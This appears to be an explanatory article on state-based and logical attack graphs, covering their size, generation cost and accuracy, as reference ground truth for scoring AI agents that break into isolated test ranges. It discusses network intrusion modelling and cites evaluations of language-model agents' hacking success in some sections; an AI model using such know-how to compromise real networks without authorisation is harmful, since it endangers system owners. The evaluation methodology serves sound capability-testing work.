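# State-based and logical attack graphs as ground truth for testing AI intrusion agents: size, cost and accuracy

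## What is an attack graph, and what would it measure in a test of AI agents?

An attack graph is a diagram of the steps by which an intruder could gain control of machines in a computer network. Security teams use attack graphs to find which weaknesses combine into a way in, and which repairs would close it. The idea dates from the 1990s, and for years analysts drew the graphs by hand. *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs* (Sheyner and Wing, 2004) reproduces one drawn by a red team (specialists who attack a network to test it) at Sandia National Laboratories. Such drawings can fill a whiteboard from floor to ceiling. By 2004 programs could generate the graphs automatically. The number of formats also grew, and *Graph Models for Cybersecurity* (Wachter, 2023) compares 70 named varieties.

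Attack graphs could also help AI developers and outside evaluators test how well AI agents, meaning language models that can run commands and react to the results, can break into networks. These tests take place in a test range, an isolated network where people can run attacks and measure them. *Cyber Ranges*, a short description from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes such ranges as safe and legal environments that may mix real hardware with virtual machines. A single run can leave a log of more than a hundred commands for somebody to judge. A reference graph is an attack graph that the evaluator treats as ground truth when judging those commands.

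### Hosts, privileges and steps

A host is a computer on the network. Sheyner and Wing describe each host by its identifier, the services it runs and the ports they listen on, its other software, and its weak points. A privilege is something the intruder can do on a host, and their model has three levels: none, user, and root, which means full administrative control. A vulnerability, or flaw, is a weakness that an attacker could exploit. It can be a weak procedure or control as well as a programming error, according to most of the definitions in NIST's *vulnerability* entry.

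An exploit step is an attacker action with preconditions (facts it needs) and effects (facts it changes), where a fact is a true-or-false statement about the network or the attacker. One step in Sheyner and Wing's worked example remotely takes over a web server. The intruder must have at least user privileges on some source host, not yet have root on the target, and be able to reach the target on port 80. The target must be running a particular flawed web service. After the step, the intruder has root on the target and the web service is no longer running. A step can therefore make a true fact false, which logical graphs usually leave out.

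A foothold is a host on which the attacker can already run code. Footholds matter because firewalls tend to restrict traffic between a company's own machines less than traffic from outside. The goal is a fact the evaluator names in advance, such as "the attacker can run code on the database server". A route is an ordered sequence of exploit steps from the attacker's starting point to that goal.

### One small network, drawn twice

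*Attack Graph Generation on HPC Clusters* (Li and Hale, 2025) uses an example network of three servers. The web server and the file server are open to anyone on the internet. The database server, which is the attacker's goal, accepts connections only from those two. The web server and the file server each run a flawed service that can give an attacker root access. From a foothold on either one, the attacker can exploit a flaw in the database server's operating system.

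In a state graph, every node describes the whole network at one moment. Here it is enough to list which servers the attacker controls:

| Servers under the attacker's control | Servers the attacker can take next |
|---|---|
| none | web, file |
| web | file, database |
| file | web, database |
| web and file | database |
| web and database | (goal) |
| file and database | (goal) |
| web, file and database | (goal) |

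That makes seven nodes and, if the attacker stops at the goal, seven arrows between them. The eighth combination, the database server alone, cannot occur because the attacker needs a foothold on a public server to reach the database. Four routes lead from top to bottom: web then database, file then database, and two longer ones in which the attacker takes both public servers before the database.

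A logical graph has no node for the network as a whole. Its nodes are single facts and the rule applications that connect them:

| Fact | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Attacker runs code on the web server | attacker is on the internet AND the internet reaches the web server AND the web service has a flaw |
| Attacker runs code on the file server | attacker is on the internet AND the internet reaches the file server AND the file service has a flaw |
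| Attacker runs code on the database server | (attacker runs code on the web server AND it reaches the database AND the database has a flaw) OR (attacker runs code on the file server AND it reaches the database AND the database has a flaw) |

Each group of facts joined by AND is one rule application, and OR means that either group is enough. The four rule applications, the three facts in the left column and the eight facts about the starting situation make 15 nodes. *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation* (Ou, Boyer and McQueen, 2006), which describes building such graphs with a program called MulVAL, says that a state graph shows how an attack can happen, while a logical graph shows why it can. A program can still list the routes in a logical graph by following the dependencies. But no single node means "the attacker now holds the web server and the file server, and nothing else",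 so an evaluator who wants to know where an agent stood at some moment has to work it out by marking the facts that were true by then.

At this scale the logical graph is the larger of the two, but the state graph grows much faster as servers are added. If the network has *k* public servers instead of two, all of them flawed and all able to reach the database, the state graph has 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 nodes and the logical graph has 6*k* + 3. With four public servers, the state graph has 31 nodes and the logical graph has 27. With twenty, the counts are 2,097,151 and 123.

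An attack graph grows polynomially when its size follows a fixed power of the number of hosts, *n*. At *n*², going from 10 hosts to 20 increases the graph from 100 nodes to 400. Growth is exponential when each added host multiplies the size. At 2ⁿ, the same change increases the graph from 1,024 nodes to 1,048,576. *A Layered Reference Model for Penetration Testing with Reinforcement Learning and Attack Graphs* (Cody, 2022) gives growth rates of 2ⁿ for methods that list states, *n*² for MulVAL, and *n*³ and *n* log *n* for other designs. At 50 hosts, *n*² is 2,500, while 2ⁿ is more than a quadrillion. These rates ignore constant factors, and an actual network may stay well below the worst case.

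### What a reference graph adds to a success score

The simplest way to score an agent is by whether it reached the goal. Suppose two agents fail on the three-server network, so both score zero. The first takes the web server, then the file server, and runs out of time. The second spends its whole run attacking the database server from the internet, which the firewall blocks. With a reference graph, the evaluator can see that the first agent was one step from the goal and had taken one unnecessary step, while the second was still two steps away and had tried only attacks that could not work.

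Partial credit of this kind already changes how test results can be interpreted. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,148 test ranges in which an agent has to break into three hosts in order, each reachable only from the one before. Besides the success rate, it reports chain progress, which is how far along the chain an agent got, as a share of the whole chain, averaged over runs. When the task named the target services and their known flaws, the best agent, Kimi-K3, succeeded in 55.7% of runs, with chain progress of 64.6%. GPT-5.6-Luna succeeded in 23.5%, with chain progress of 32.9%. The success rates alone would not have shown that GPT-5.6-Luna was worse both at taking the first host and at continuing from there. It took the first host in 44.3% of runs, against 73.8% for Kimi-K3, and after taking it, failed to finish the chain 47.0% of the time, against 24.5%.

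Depth is fairly easy to record when there is only one chain. Relevance is harder to record, and an attack graph helps with it. In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) selected ten multi-host networks and used an attack-graph model to write a reference solution for each. They then went through the logs of the best existing agent set-up by hand and marked which tasks a successful attack required. Depending on the language model and the network, 47–90% of the tasks were irrelevant, such as guessing passwords or attacking services that had no flaw. The agent carried out 6–41% of the relevant tasks with the wrong commands. The two failings presumably need separate remedies, since better commands do little for an agent that attacks the wrong machine. The models tested were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which have since been overtaken, so the percentages describe agents in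 2025, but the method still applies to newer ones.

A list of milestones takes less work to build than a graph. *From Assistant to Agent* (2026) defines reference milestones for 20 penetration-testing tasks (authorised break-ins that look for weaknesses) and checks each agent's run against them by hand. A list works well when there is one sensible route to the target. On the three-server network, though, an agent that had taken the file server and was about to take the database from there would get no credit under the list "web server, then database server", whereas a graph can include both routes.

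### Tractable and trustworthy

All this assumes that the evaluator has a reference graph and that the graph is right, but an evaluator can have a graph that is wrong.

A graph is tractable if a program can build it at the size of the test range and then use it to check whether a step was possible from a given state and whether it lies on any route to the goal. Li and Hale generated a state graph for a network of 150 computers, a fifth of them flawed. It had 5,859,375 states and 56,640,625 edges, took up 13.5 GB, and took two machines of a computing cluster a little over two minutes to generate. The graph was manageable because of the network's layout. Thirty flawed computers could in principle give over a billion combinations, but the attacker could reach each workstation only through its server, which ruled out most of them. Ou and colleagues, using an older state-listing tool, got 10 million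 edges from 10 hosts with five flaws each, so the number of hosts alone is a poor guide to the time and memory needed. Size also limits who can check the result. An administrator can still inspect Sheyner and Wing's 362-state graph on screen, but a graph with nearly six million states is too large for anyone to read through.

An attack graph is trustworthy if its edges work on the live network and no working routes are missing. Sheyner and Wing call such a graph "sound" and "exhaustive". Their method guarantees both properties, but only with respect to the network model it is given. They warn that an administrator who builds the model using only an external vulnerability scanner may miss important attacks. Cody calls the general difficulty of tying a graph to the real network the grounding problem, and argues that researchers have neglected it.

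Tung, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *AEGIS* that tools like MulVAL generate attack graphs from existing vulnerability data without checking that the exploits work, so some edges may fail in practice. Their own system adds an exploit to the graph only after trying it on the actual machines, in their case a 46-host network for a defence exercise. Jiang and colleagues tested 1,840 candidate ranges that all had a valid route in theory, because their software had matched what each exploit step needs against what the previous one provides. An agent with instructions for every step completed 1,148 of the attacks, or 62.4%. A step can fail because, for example, a tool is missing from the compromised host or a firewall blocks the connection back to the attacker. A failure doesn't always mean the route was bad, since a stronger model retried 150 of the rejected ranges and completed 12.

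Missing routes are harder to count, because someone has to know about them first. *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* (2026) compares automatically generated logical graphs with human annotations on 54 tasks. On average, the graphs covered 53.7% of the flaws the annotators had listed, and the annotators may have missed some too. Jiang and colleagues provide one attack shown to work for each of their ranges, but they do not claim that it is the only one.

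If the reference graph contains a false edge, an evaluator will penalize an agent for skipping a step that would never have worked. A missing route causes the evaluator to mark useful work as irrelevant, which most hurts agents that find ways in that the range's builders did not think of. Evaluators can test for a false edge by running the step, but successful runs along the known routes, however many, cannot show that no other route exists.

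## Why does listing every state of a network grow exponentially?

A state graph contains every route that its network model allows, but its size is a drawback. When an attacker can take several steps in any order, the graph needs a separate state for every combination of steps taken so far. Each additional step of this kind doubles the number of combinations.

### What a state graph records

Building a state graph starts with describing the network as a set of variables. In Sheyner and Wing's example, each host has five Boolean (true-or-false) variables. Three record whether certain services are running, and two record whether certain other weaknesses are present. Further variables record which hosts can reach each other, whether the intruder has scanned the network, and what privilege the intruder has on each host. Privilege has three levels (none, user and root), so it takes two Boolean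 variables per host. A state gives a value to every variable, so *v* Boolean variables allow 2ᵛ states.

Sheyner, Haines, Jha, Lippmann and Wing gave a formal definition in a 2002 paper, which Longstaff and Wing (2004) reprinted in *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project*. An attack graph is a tuple *G* = (*S*, *τ*, *S*₀, *Sₛ*), where

- *S* is a set of states;
- *τ* ⊆ *S* × *S* is the transition relation, which contains the pair (*s*, *s*′) if some exploit step has preconditions that hold in *s* and effects that turn *s* into *s*′;
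- *S*₀ is the set of initial states;
- *Sₛ* is the set of success states, in which the intruder has reached the goal.

A route is a path from a state in *S*₀ to a state in *Sₛ*. Since each state describes the whole network, the goal can combine several conditions. In the 2002 example, the intruder has to get root access on a database host without setting off the intrusion detection system (software that watches for attacks), so one variable records whether an alarm has sounded.

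The approach goes back to 1998, when Phillips and Swiler, in *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis*, proposed graphs whose nodes combine the machines an attacker has reached, the attacker's access level, and the effects of the attack so far, such as a changed access rule. Each edge represents one action by the attacker or by an unwitting user who, for example, runs a program the attacker planted. They preferred this to fault trees, the standard tool of risk analysis, partly because a fault tree cannot show an attacker who leaves a machine, moves to two others and returns with higher privileges.

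Phillips and Swiler warned that generating nodes for every subset of machines would be impossible even for small systems, so the designer would have to choose carefully which machines to treat as a group. They also admitted that they had not yet generated a graph of realistic size, and the example in their follow-up paper with colleagues had two hosts. Seven years after the first paper, Lippmann and Ingols (2005), in *An Annotated Review of Past Papers on Attack Graphs*, found that no system had analysed a network of more than 20 hosts.

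### Counting the states

The simplest case is a network of *n* hosts with one flaw each, where the attacker can reach every host from the start and never loses one already taken. Each host is either taken or not, so there are 2ⁿ states. In each transition, the attacker takes one of the *n* hosts while already holding any combination of the other *n* − 1, so there are *n* · 2ⁿ⁻¹ transitions. With ten hosts, there are 1,024 states and 5,120 transitions.

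An attacker can also take all ten hosts in 10!, or 3,628,800, different orders. The state graph is much smaller than a list of those orders because routes that have taken the same hosts lead to the same state, but it still needs a state for every combination of hosts.

If the attacker has to get user privileges on a host before getting root, each host has three conditions instead of two, and the number of states becomes 3ⁿ. In a chain, by contrast, the attacker can reach each host only from the one before, so the order is fixed and each host adds just one state.

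| Network of *n* hosts | States | Transitions | Ten hosts | States for fifty hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, one step per host | *n* + 1 | *n* | 11 states, 10 transitions | 51 |
| All reachable, one step per host | 2ⁿ | *n* · 2ⁿ⁻¹ | 1,024 states, 5,120 transitions | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| All reachable, user then root | 3ⁿ | 2*n* · 3ⁿ⁻¹ | 59,049 states, 393,660 transitions | 7.2 × 10²³ |

A test range that consists of a single chain, like the three-host ranges in RangeFactory, is therefore easy to model with a state graph, but a range with many vulnerable machines on one open subnet is not. Even a modest office can have fifty machines.

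Stopping the search after a fixed number of steps can keep the graph small. On the open network of fifty hosts, an attacker who has taken at most three hosts can be in only 20,876 states. Lippmann and Ingols describe a program, NetSPA, that produced graphs for a 17-host network in under 90 seconds with a depth limit of three. The limit is a drawback for a reference graph because it leaves out every longer route, and evaluators often want to test long routes through several hosts.

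### How a model checker can list every attack

Model checking automatically tests whether a formal model of a system has a given property. Engineers use it to find errors in circuit designs and communication protocols. For attack graphs, the property is usually a safety property, a statement that something bad never happens. In temporal logic, this is written AG(¬unsafe), which means that on all paths (A), at every point (G), the state is not unsafe. "Unsafe" might mean that the intruder has root on the database host.

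If the property is false, an ordinary model checker returns a counterexample, which is one sequence of steps ending in an unsafe state. Ritchey and Ammann had already used a model checker to find single attacks on a network. Sheyner, Jha, Wing and their colleagues changed the procedure to return all the counterexamples as a graph. *Scenario Graphs Applied to Security* (Wing, 2003) summarizes the two algorithms they used.

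One algorithm is symbolic, meaning that it handles whole sets of states at once. It stores each set as a binary decision diagram, a compact way of writing down a yes-or-no function of Boolean variables. The diagram can be tiny even when the set is huge. For example, if the only variables are "host 1 taken", "host 2 taken" and so on, the set of all 1,024 states of the open ten-host network is the function that is always true, and its diagram has a single node. The algorithm works as follows:

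1. Build diagrams for the initial states and for the transition relation.
2. Compute all the states that are reachable from the initial ones.
3. Among those, find every state from which an unsafe state is reachable. To do this, start with the unsafe states, add every state that has a transition into the set, and repeat until the set stops growing.
4. Keep only the transitions between states in that set.

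On the three-server network of the previous section, step 3 starts with the three states in which the attacker holds the database server. The next round adds the three states in which the attacker holds only one or both of the public servers. The round after that adds the starting state, in which the attacker holds no servers, so all seven states belong in the graph.

The alternative is an explicit-state algorithm, which visits states one at a time. Sheyner's doctoral thesis, *Scenario Graphs and Attack Graphs* (2004), describes it in detail. The program starts in the initial state, tries every exploit step whose preconditions hold, and stores each new state in a table. When a step leads to a state already in the table, the program records the edge but does not explore that state again. On the three-server network, it might first reach "web and file" by way of the web server, then add only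 an edge when it reaches that state again by way of the file server. In the same pass, the program works out which states can be part of an attack and drops the rest.

The explicit-state algorithm can also handle liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. For example, a user who asks for access to a server must eventually get it, and an attacker could violate this property by permanently disabling the server. To find violations, the algorithm combines the network model with an automaton (an abstract machine with a finite number of states) that accepts exactly the runs that violate the property.

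The graphs from both algorithms are sound, exhaustive and succinct, where succinct means that every state and transition is part of some successful attack. A successful attack can include steps the attacker doesn't need, so the graph includes them too. Suppose the goal is root on one particular host in the open ten-host network. The attacker can get it in a single step, but can also take any combination of the other nine hosts first. All 512 combinations can still lead to the goal, so all 512 are in the graph. Each extra host that could serve as a detour doubles that number.

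Sheyner and colleagues argued in the 2002 paper that working backwards from the goal can save a lot of space, because the search never explores flaws irrelevant to the goal. This helps when a flaw is on a machine from which an attacker can't go any further, but much less on an open network, where every machine is a possible stepping stone to every other.

### Many variables, few reachable states

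The explicit-state algorithm did much better on attack graphs than the symbolic one. Sheyner at first could not process a small model with about 600 reachable states using the symbolic algorithm, because the diagrams became too large. A better ordering of the variables allowed the run to finish, but it took more than two hours. The explicit-state algorithm processed 108 test cases. The largest had 46,000 states and 838,000 edges and took 38 seconds on a 1 GHz Pentium III.

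Most possible states of a network are not reachable. The example network in Longstaff and Wing has two target hosts and four kinds of attack. Its model has 91 bits, which allow about 2.5 × 10²⁷ states, but only 101 are reachable. An enlarged version has 229 bits and 6,190 reachable states. Many variables never change during an attack, such as the connections between hosts in Sheyner and Wing's example. Some combinations of bits also have no meaning. With two bits for each host's privilege, n hosts have 4ⁿ possible settings, but only 3ⁿ are meaningful because each host's privilege must be none, user or root.

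An explicit-state search visits only reachable states. The symbolic algorithm must first build a diagram of the transition relation over all the variables, even when few states are reachable, and Sheyner reports that this could take hours. Wing calls the combination of many variables and few reachable states a "double whammy" against the symbolic method, but cautions that the comparison is not definitive, since the team had not tried to tune the symbolic version and it might do better in other applications.

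Enlarging the network raised the run time from about 5 seconds to 2 hours, but model checking took only 5 minutes of that. The rest went on the team's own slow procedure for generating the graph, which they were still improving. Lippmann and Ingols point to the rise from seconds to hours after a small increase in network size, and it has served as evidence that model checking scales badly. The enlargement added two hosts, four kinds of attack, several flaws and a more flexible firewall, and the number of reachable states grew about 61-fold. Since 5 minutes is 60 times as long as 5 seconds, the search time grew roughly in proportion to the number of reachable states. Better programming could not have reduced that number.

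The final graph for the enlarged network has 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges. These counts depend partly on how the team defined a state, which includes the intruder's next move as well as the situation on the network. A situation with six available moves therefore appears as at least six nodes. On the open ten-host network, the same convention would turn 1,024 states into 5,121 without giving the attacker any new options. State counts from different tools are therefore hard to compare unless the tools define a state in the same way.

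### Time and memory

In Sheyner's 108 test cases, the running time of the explicit-state program rises linearly with the number of edges, at a fitted rate of 0.112 seconds per thousand edges. At that rate the largest case would take 94 seconds instead of the reported 38, so the linear trend is probably more reliable than the fitted slope. A program that has to write down every edge can hardly do better than linear time, so when it takes too long, the cause is the size of the graph.

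In the test by Ou and colleagues, Sheyner's tool took about 15 minutes to produce a graph with 10 million edges. That is 0.09 seconds per thousand edges, close to Sheyner's own rate. The graph has nearly 2,000 times as many edges as the 5,120 in the counting example, which also has ten hosts. This may be because five flaws on a host give the attacker several ways to make the same move and more intermediate positions to stop at. Lippmann and Ingols mention a study by Ortalo and colleagues in which the full graph often could not be computed even for a single Unix host with only 13 flaws.

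Ou and colleagues attribute part of the growth to routes that differ only in the order of independent steps. Partial-order reduction can remove these duplicates by exploring one order instead of many equivalent ones, but they note that the remaining graph could still be exponential in size.

Memory is often a tighter limit than time, since the program has to remember every state it has seen. Sheyner tried two ways of storing less:

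- **Hashcompact mode** keeps an 8-byte fingerprint of each state in place of the full description. Two different states can have the same fingerprint. The search then skips the second one, possibly along with everything beyond it, and may add an edge that does not exist in the model.
- **Traceback mode** keeps 14 bytes per state, enough to record which earlier state the search came from and by which step. From this the program can rebuild the full state when it needs to compare two of them. The search still covers everything, but it takes longer.

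Hashcompact mode is a bad choice for a reference graph because it can add false edges and leave out routes, and the output doesn't mark where these errors are. Traceback mode is safe, but neither mode changes the number of states, so on an open network the savings would make room for only a few more hosts.

### A graph of 150 computers

A computing cluster offers more memory and processors. Li and Hale used one to generate the 13.5 GB graph mentioned earlier, for a network of 150 computers, 20% of them flawed. The network is a tree in which the attacker can start with any server and then move on to the workstations behind it.

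Their program first expands states from the starting point until there are enough to share out. Each machine in the cluster explores its share separately, then one machine merges the partial graphs and removes duplicates. With two machines running 40 threads (parallel strands of work) each, the run took 136.62 seconds. Preparing the work took 0.48 seconds, exploring took 65.65 and merging took 69.47. Merging the edges alone took 42.29 seconds, and sending data between the machines took another 23.95.

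Li and Hale compared graph generation on two, three and four machines with 8 threads each. The total time rose with each added machine, because every additional machine had to send its partial graph to the one doing the merging. Exploring took about as long with four machines as with two. A likely explanation is that the machines were repeating each other's work. Each one explores without access to the states the others have found, and when an attacker can reach the same state by taking the same steps in many different orders, several machines will find it. Within a single machine, where the threads share their results, doubling the number of threads cut the exploring time by about half.

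Additional machines do help with memory. A typical machine in the cluster had about 30 GB, and the machine that merges must hold both its own partial graph and the one it is receiving. Li and Hale also suggest leaving the partial graphs unmerged, which would remove the slowest phase, but an evaluator would then have to search several overlapping graphs to look up a state.

The run took an average of 0.0024 seconds per thousand edges, about 46 times as fast as Sheyner's fitted rate from 2004. On an open network, each new host at least doubles the graph, so a 46-fold speed-up allows at most five more hosts in the same time.

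### Where the six million states come from

Li and Hale's count of 5,859,375 states equals 3 × 5⁹, which suggests a layout that would produce it. The reconstruction below is not in their paper, but it reproduces both the number of states and the number of edges exactly.

Take a branch that consists of one flawed server with two flawed workstations behind it. It can be in five states: nothing taken, only the server taken, the server and the first workstation, the server and the second workstation, or all three. There are five transitions between these states, one to take the server and four to take the workstations in either order. A smaller branch, with one flawed workstation behind its server, has three states and two transitions. Now suppose that the network has nine of the larger branches and one of the smaller:

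| Branch | How many | States in each | Transitions in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server with two workstations | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Server with one workstation | 1 | 3 | 2 |

What the attacker does in one branch has no effect on the others, so every state of one branch can occur together with every state of the rest. The number of states for the whole network is

5⁹ × 3 = 5,859,375.

Each transition changes one branch and leaves the other nine as they are. A larger branch has 5 transitions, and the other branches can be in any of 5⁸ × 3 combinations at the time. The smaller branch has 2 transitions, and the others can be in any of 5⁹ combinations. The total is

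9 × 5 × (5⁸ × 3) + 2 × 5⁹ = 52,734,375 + 3,906,250 = 56,640,625.

Both numbers are unlikely to match by accident. A branch with *w* flawed workstations has 2ʷ + 1 states, and if each flawed machine has one flaw and each workstation belongs to one server, only this mix of branches gives 5,859,375 states. This layout also determines the number of transitions, so the transition count serves as a check. The layout has 29 flawed machines, although 20% of 150 is 30. The thirtieth may be a workstation behind a server without a flaw, where the attacker could never reach it and it would add no states.

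Drawn separately, the ten branches would have 48 states and 47 transitions in total. Those small graphs contain every step the attacker can take and what each step requires. Almost all of the 5.86 million states in the combined graph exist because it also records how far the attacker has got in all ten branches at once.

The difference widens with every branch. An eleventh branch with three flawed computers would add five states and five transitions to the separate drawings. In the combined graph, it would multiply the number of states by five, to 29,296,875, and raise the number of transitions to 312,500,000. At the same storage per edge, the file would grow from 13.5 GB to about 74 GB. An evaluator would gain something from the combined graph only if the branches could affect each other, for example if an alarm in one led the defenders to shut off the rest.

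## What does monotonicity assume, and why does it make the problem polynomial?

Monotonicity is the assumption that nothing an attacker does in one part of the network ruins an opportunity in another. If this holds, ten small graphs can replace nearly six million states in Li and Hale's network of 150 computers. A program that relies on monotonicity can keep one growing list of what the attacker could obtain, instead of tracking combinations of steps. The list can never be longer than the number of facts in the model.

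### The exact assumption

Monotonicity is the assumption that a successful exploit step never invalidates a fact that any exploit step needs. A step may be useless, but it can't block another step, so the attacker never has to backtrack and try a different order.

Papers often word the assumption more loosely. In *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs*, Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues (2015) write that the attacker "never relinquishes privileges once obtained". This is slightly too weak because it allows Sheyner and Wing's web server attack, in which the intruder loses no privilege but the web service stops running, so any other step that needs the service becomes impossible. The proof below depends on Lippmann and Ingols's stricter wording, that no attack removes a precondition of another.

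The proof also requires positive preconditions, meaning that no step can require a fact to be false. Otherwise, gaining a fact could block a step. Sheyner and Wing's attack breaks this rule too, because it requires that the intruder does not yet have root on the target. That requirement only prevents pointless repetition, so a modeller can drop it. Negative requirements about fixed features are also acceptable. A modeller can treat "the server lacks the patch" as a positive fact, as long as no attacker action installs the patch.

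The condition "no alarm has sounded" is harder to handle. A modeller can restate it positively as "the defenders are unaware", but any noisy step would make that false, which still breaks monotonicity. If each step is either always noisy or always silent, the modeller can delete the noisy steps and work out what the attacker can reach with the rest.

### Why the order of steps stops mattering

Let *A* be the finite set of facts in the model, and let *S* be the set of facts that are true at some moment. A step *e* has a set of preconditions, pre(*e*), and a set of effects, add(*e*). The attacker can take the step when pre(*e*) ⊆ *S*, and taking it changes *S* to *S* ∪ add(*e*). The proof goes as follows:

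1. *S* never shrinks, because a step either adds facts or leaves *S* as it was.
2. An applicable step therefore stays applicable. If *S* contains pre(*e*), so does every larger set.
3. Call a run complete if it continues until no applicable step would add a new fact. Since *A* is finite, the attacker can extend any run to a complete one.
4. Take two complete runs from the same starting facts, ending in the sets *S*₁ and *S*₂. Go through the second run step by step. Its starting facts are all in *S*₁. If everything it has gained so far is in *S*₁, then so are the preconditions of its next step, which means that the step is applicable at the end of the first run. But the first run ended because no applicable step would add anything, so *S*₁ must already contain the effects of this step. By the end of the second run, *S*₂ ⊆ *S*₁.
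5. The same argument with the runs swapped gives *S*₁ ⊆ *S*₂, so the two sets are equal.

The first half of this argument, in point 4, works even if the second run stops early, so every attack, however short, gains only facts in the final set. A program can therefore find out whether the attacker can reach a goal by carrying out one complete run, in any order, and checking whether the goal is in the result. On the open ten-host network, one run of ten steps replaces 1,024 states.

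The argument also limits the error when a modeller ignores destructive effects that exist on the real network. If preconditions are positive and the list of steps is complete, the model's final set still contains every fact that becomes true in a real attack, so the model can overstate but not understate what an attacker could gain.

### Repeat until nothing changes

The algorithm is short:

1. Mark the starting facts as true.
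2. Find every step whose preconditions all have marks.
3. Mark the effects of those steps.
4. If this added a mark, go back to 2. Otherwise, stop.

Each pass through steps 2 and 3 is a round. Every round but the last marks at least one new fact, so the number of rounds is at most one more than the number of facts that were false at the start.

The three-server network has eight starting facts and four exploit steps:

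| Round | Steps that add something | Facts added | True facts afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 8 |
| 1 | internet to web server; internet to file server | attacker runs code on the web server; attacker runs code on the file server | 10 |
| 2 | web server to database; file server to database | attacker runs code on the database server | 11 |
| 3 | none | none | 11 |

Checking four steps in each of three rounds takes 12 checks, which is no improvement on a state graph with seven nodes. The saving appears on larger networks. With twenty public servers, there are 40 steps and still three rounds, so the program makes 120 checks, while the state graph has 2,097,151 nodes. On the layout reconstructed for Li and Hale's network, the program marks ten servers in the first round and 19 workstations in the second. It stops after the third round, having made 87 checks.

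A chain of hosts is the easiest layout for a state graph but the slowest for this algorithm, because each round adds only one host. A chain of fifty takes 51 rounds and 2,550 checks. Most of these checks are unnecessary because they test steps that the program has already applied or cannot apply yet. The program can avoid them by keeping a count of each step's missing preconditions, lowering it whenever one becomes true, and applying the step when the count reaches zero. It then handles each step's preconditions only once, which takes 150 operations if each step in the chain has three.

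The algorithm handles circular dependencies correctly. In an example from Ou and colleagues, an attacker with root on a workstation can write files there, and an attacker who can write files there can plant a program that leads to root. If neither fact is true at the start and no other step leads to either, the algorithm marks neither. Logicians call the set of marked facts a least fixed point, the smallest set that contains the starting facts and that no step can enlarge.

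### The 2002 proposal and its cost

Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik proposed this approach for attack graphs in *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* (2002). Wachter calls their design an exploit dependency graph. Each fact, or "attribute", is true or false and has a label for the layer in which it first becomes true. On the three-server network, the facts that are true at the start are in layer 0, control of the two public servers is in layer 1, and control of the database server is in layer 2. A layer number can be lower than the number of steps an attacker needs. If breaking into the database server took a password from each public server, control of it would still be in layer 2, but the attacker would need three steps.

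Lippmann and Ingols describe this labelling as a preliminary phase. Further algorithms use the labels to trace routes to a chosen goal and list every exploit that could help the attacker reach it. For the 2002 demonstration, the team analysed an artificial network of three hosts and six flaws by hand. Researchers at George Mason University later built the algorithm into a tool, Topological Vulnerability Analysis, and used it on networks of up to 17 hosts.

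Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient Attack Graph Analysis through Approximate Inference*, give a formal definition of graphs of this type. The graph is *G* = (*E* ∪ *C*, *R*ᵣ ∪ *R*ᵢ), where

- *E* is the set of exploits;
- *C* is the set of conditions, which are the facts;
- *R*ᵣ ⊆ *C* × *E* contains the "require" edges, from each condition to the exploits that need it;
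- *R*ᵢ ⊆ *E* × *C* contains the "imply" edges, from each exploit to the conditions it brings about.

The graph for the three-server network has four exploits, 11 conditions, 12 require edges and four imply edges. Ou and colleagues consider such a graph equivalent in meaning to their logical graphs, though its arrows run the other way, from causes to consequences.

Ammann and his co-authors gave an upper bound of O(|*A*|² · |*E*|) on the running time, where |*A*| is the number of attributes and |*E*| the number of exploits. The O means the time grows no faster than this expression, apart from a constant factor. The repeat-until-stable algorithm has the same bound because it takes at most |*A*| + 1 rounds, checks |*E*| exploits in each round, and looks up at most |*A*| preconditions per exploit.

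Ou and colleagues expressed the bound in terms of the number of hosts, *N*. A typical exploit involves a source host and a target host, so there are on the order of *N*² exploits. The 2002 paper does not specify how the number of attributes grows with *N*. Ou and colleagues assumed that the attributes include the connections between hosts, which also number about *N*². The bound then becomes (*N*²)² · *N*² = *N*⁶.

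The *N*⁶ bound is polynomial, but doubling the number of hosts multiplies it by 64. It is larger than 2ᴺ for networks of 2 to 29 hosts, though at 50 hosts it is much smaller, at 1.6 × 10¹⁰ compared with 1.1 × 10¹⁵. But Lippmann and Ingols wanted graphs for company networks of 10,000 to 100,000 hosts, and at 10,000 hosts the bound is 10²⁴. They thought only algorithms with linear or quadratic growth would be practical at that scale.

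Ou and colleagues call *N*⁶ a very conservative estimate, and they could not find measurements of the 2002 algorithm on large networks. Much of the excess comes from counting connections as if the attacker could gain them one by one. In a network with fixed firewall rules, a connection is either present from the start or never present, so it can't add a round. If the attacker can gain two privileges on each host, there are at most 2*N* + 1 rounds. With *N*² steps and three preconditions per step, the algorithm looks up about 6*N*³ preconditions, or 3*N*² if it keeps a count of each step's unmet preconditions. For 100 hosts, that is 6 million or 30,000 lookups, compared with 10¹² for *N*⁶. Ou and colleagues proved a quadratic bound for MulVAL.

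Lippmann and Ingols point out that the 2002 method requires a list, fixed in advance, of which hosts can reach each other, so it can't represent an attacker who takes over a firewall and changes its rules. Monotonicity doesn't require this restriction. A model could include a step that opens a port, since doing so adds a fact. The attacker could then gain up to *N*² connections as well as the privileges, and the limit on the number of rounds would rise accordingly.

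### What the graph leaves out

An exploit dependency graph leaves out the combinations of facts that a state graph lists, along with the order and timing of the attacker's actions. The algorithm's rounds don't measure time, since one step may take an attacker a minute and another in the same round may take a week. The graph still contains everything the attacker can gain, and an evaluator can trace each gain back to the flaws and connections that allowed it.

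O'Reilly's *10.3. Attack Graph*, a section of the book *Information Assurance*, states that the dependency form loses no information under monotonicity. This is correct for the routes an attacker could take, because any sequence is valid if each step comes after the steps that supply its preconditions. But the order in which a particular agent worked has to come from the logs. Lippmann and Ingols add that the graph may not preserve changes made during an attack, such as a new password or a patched flaw, that a forensic investigator might need to know about.

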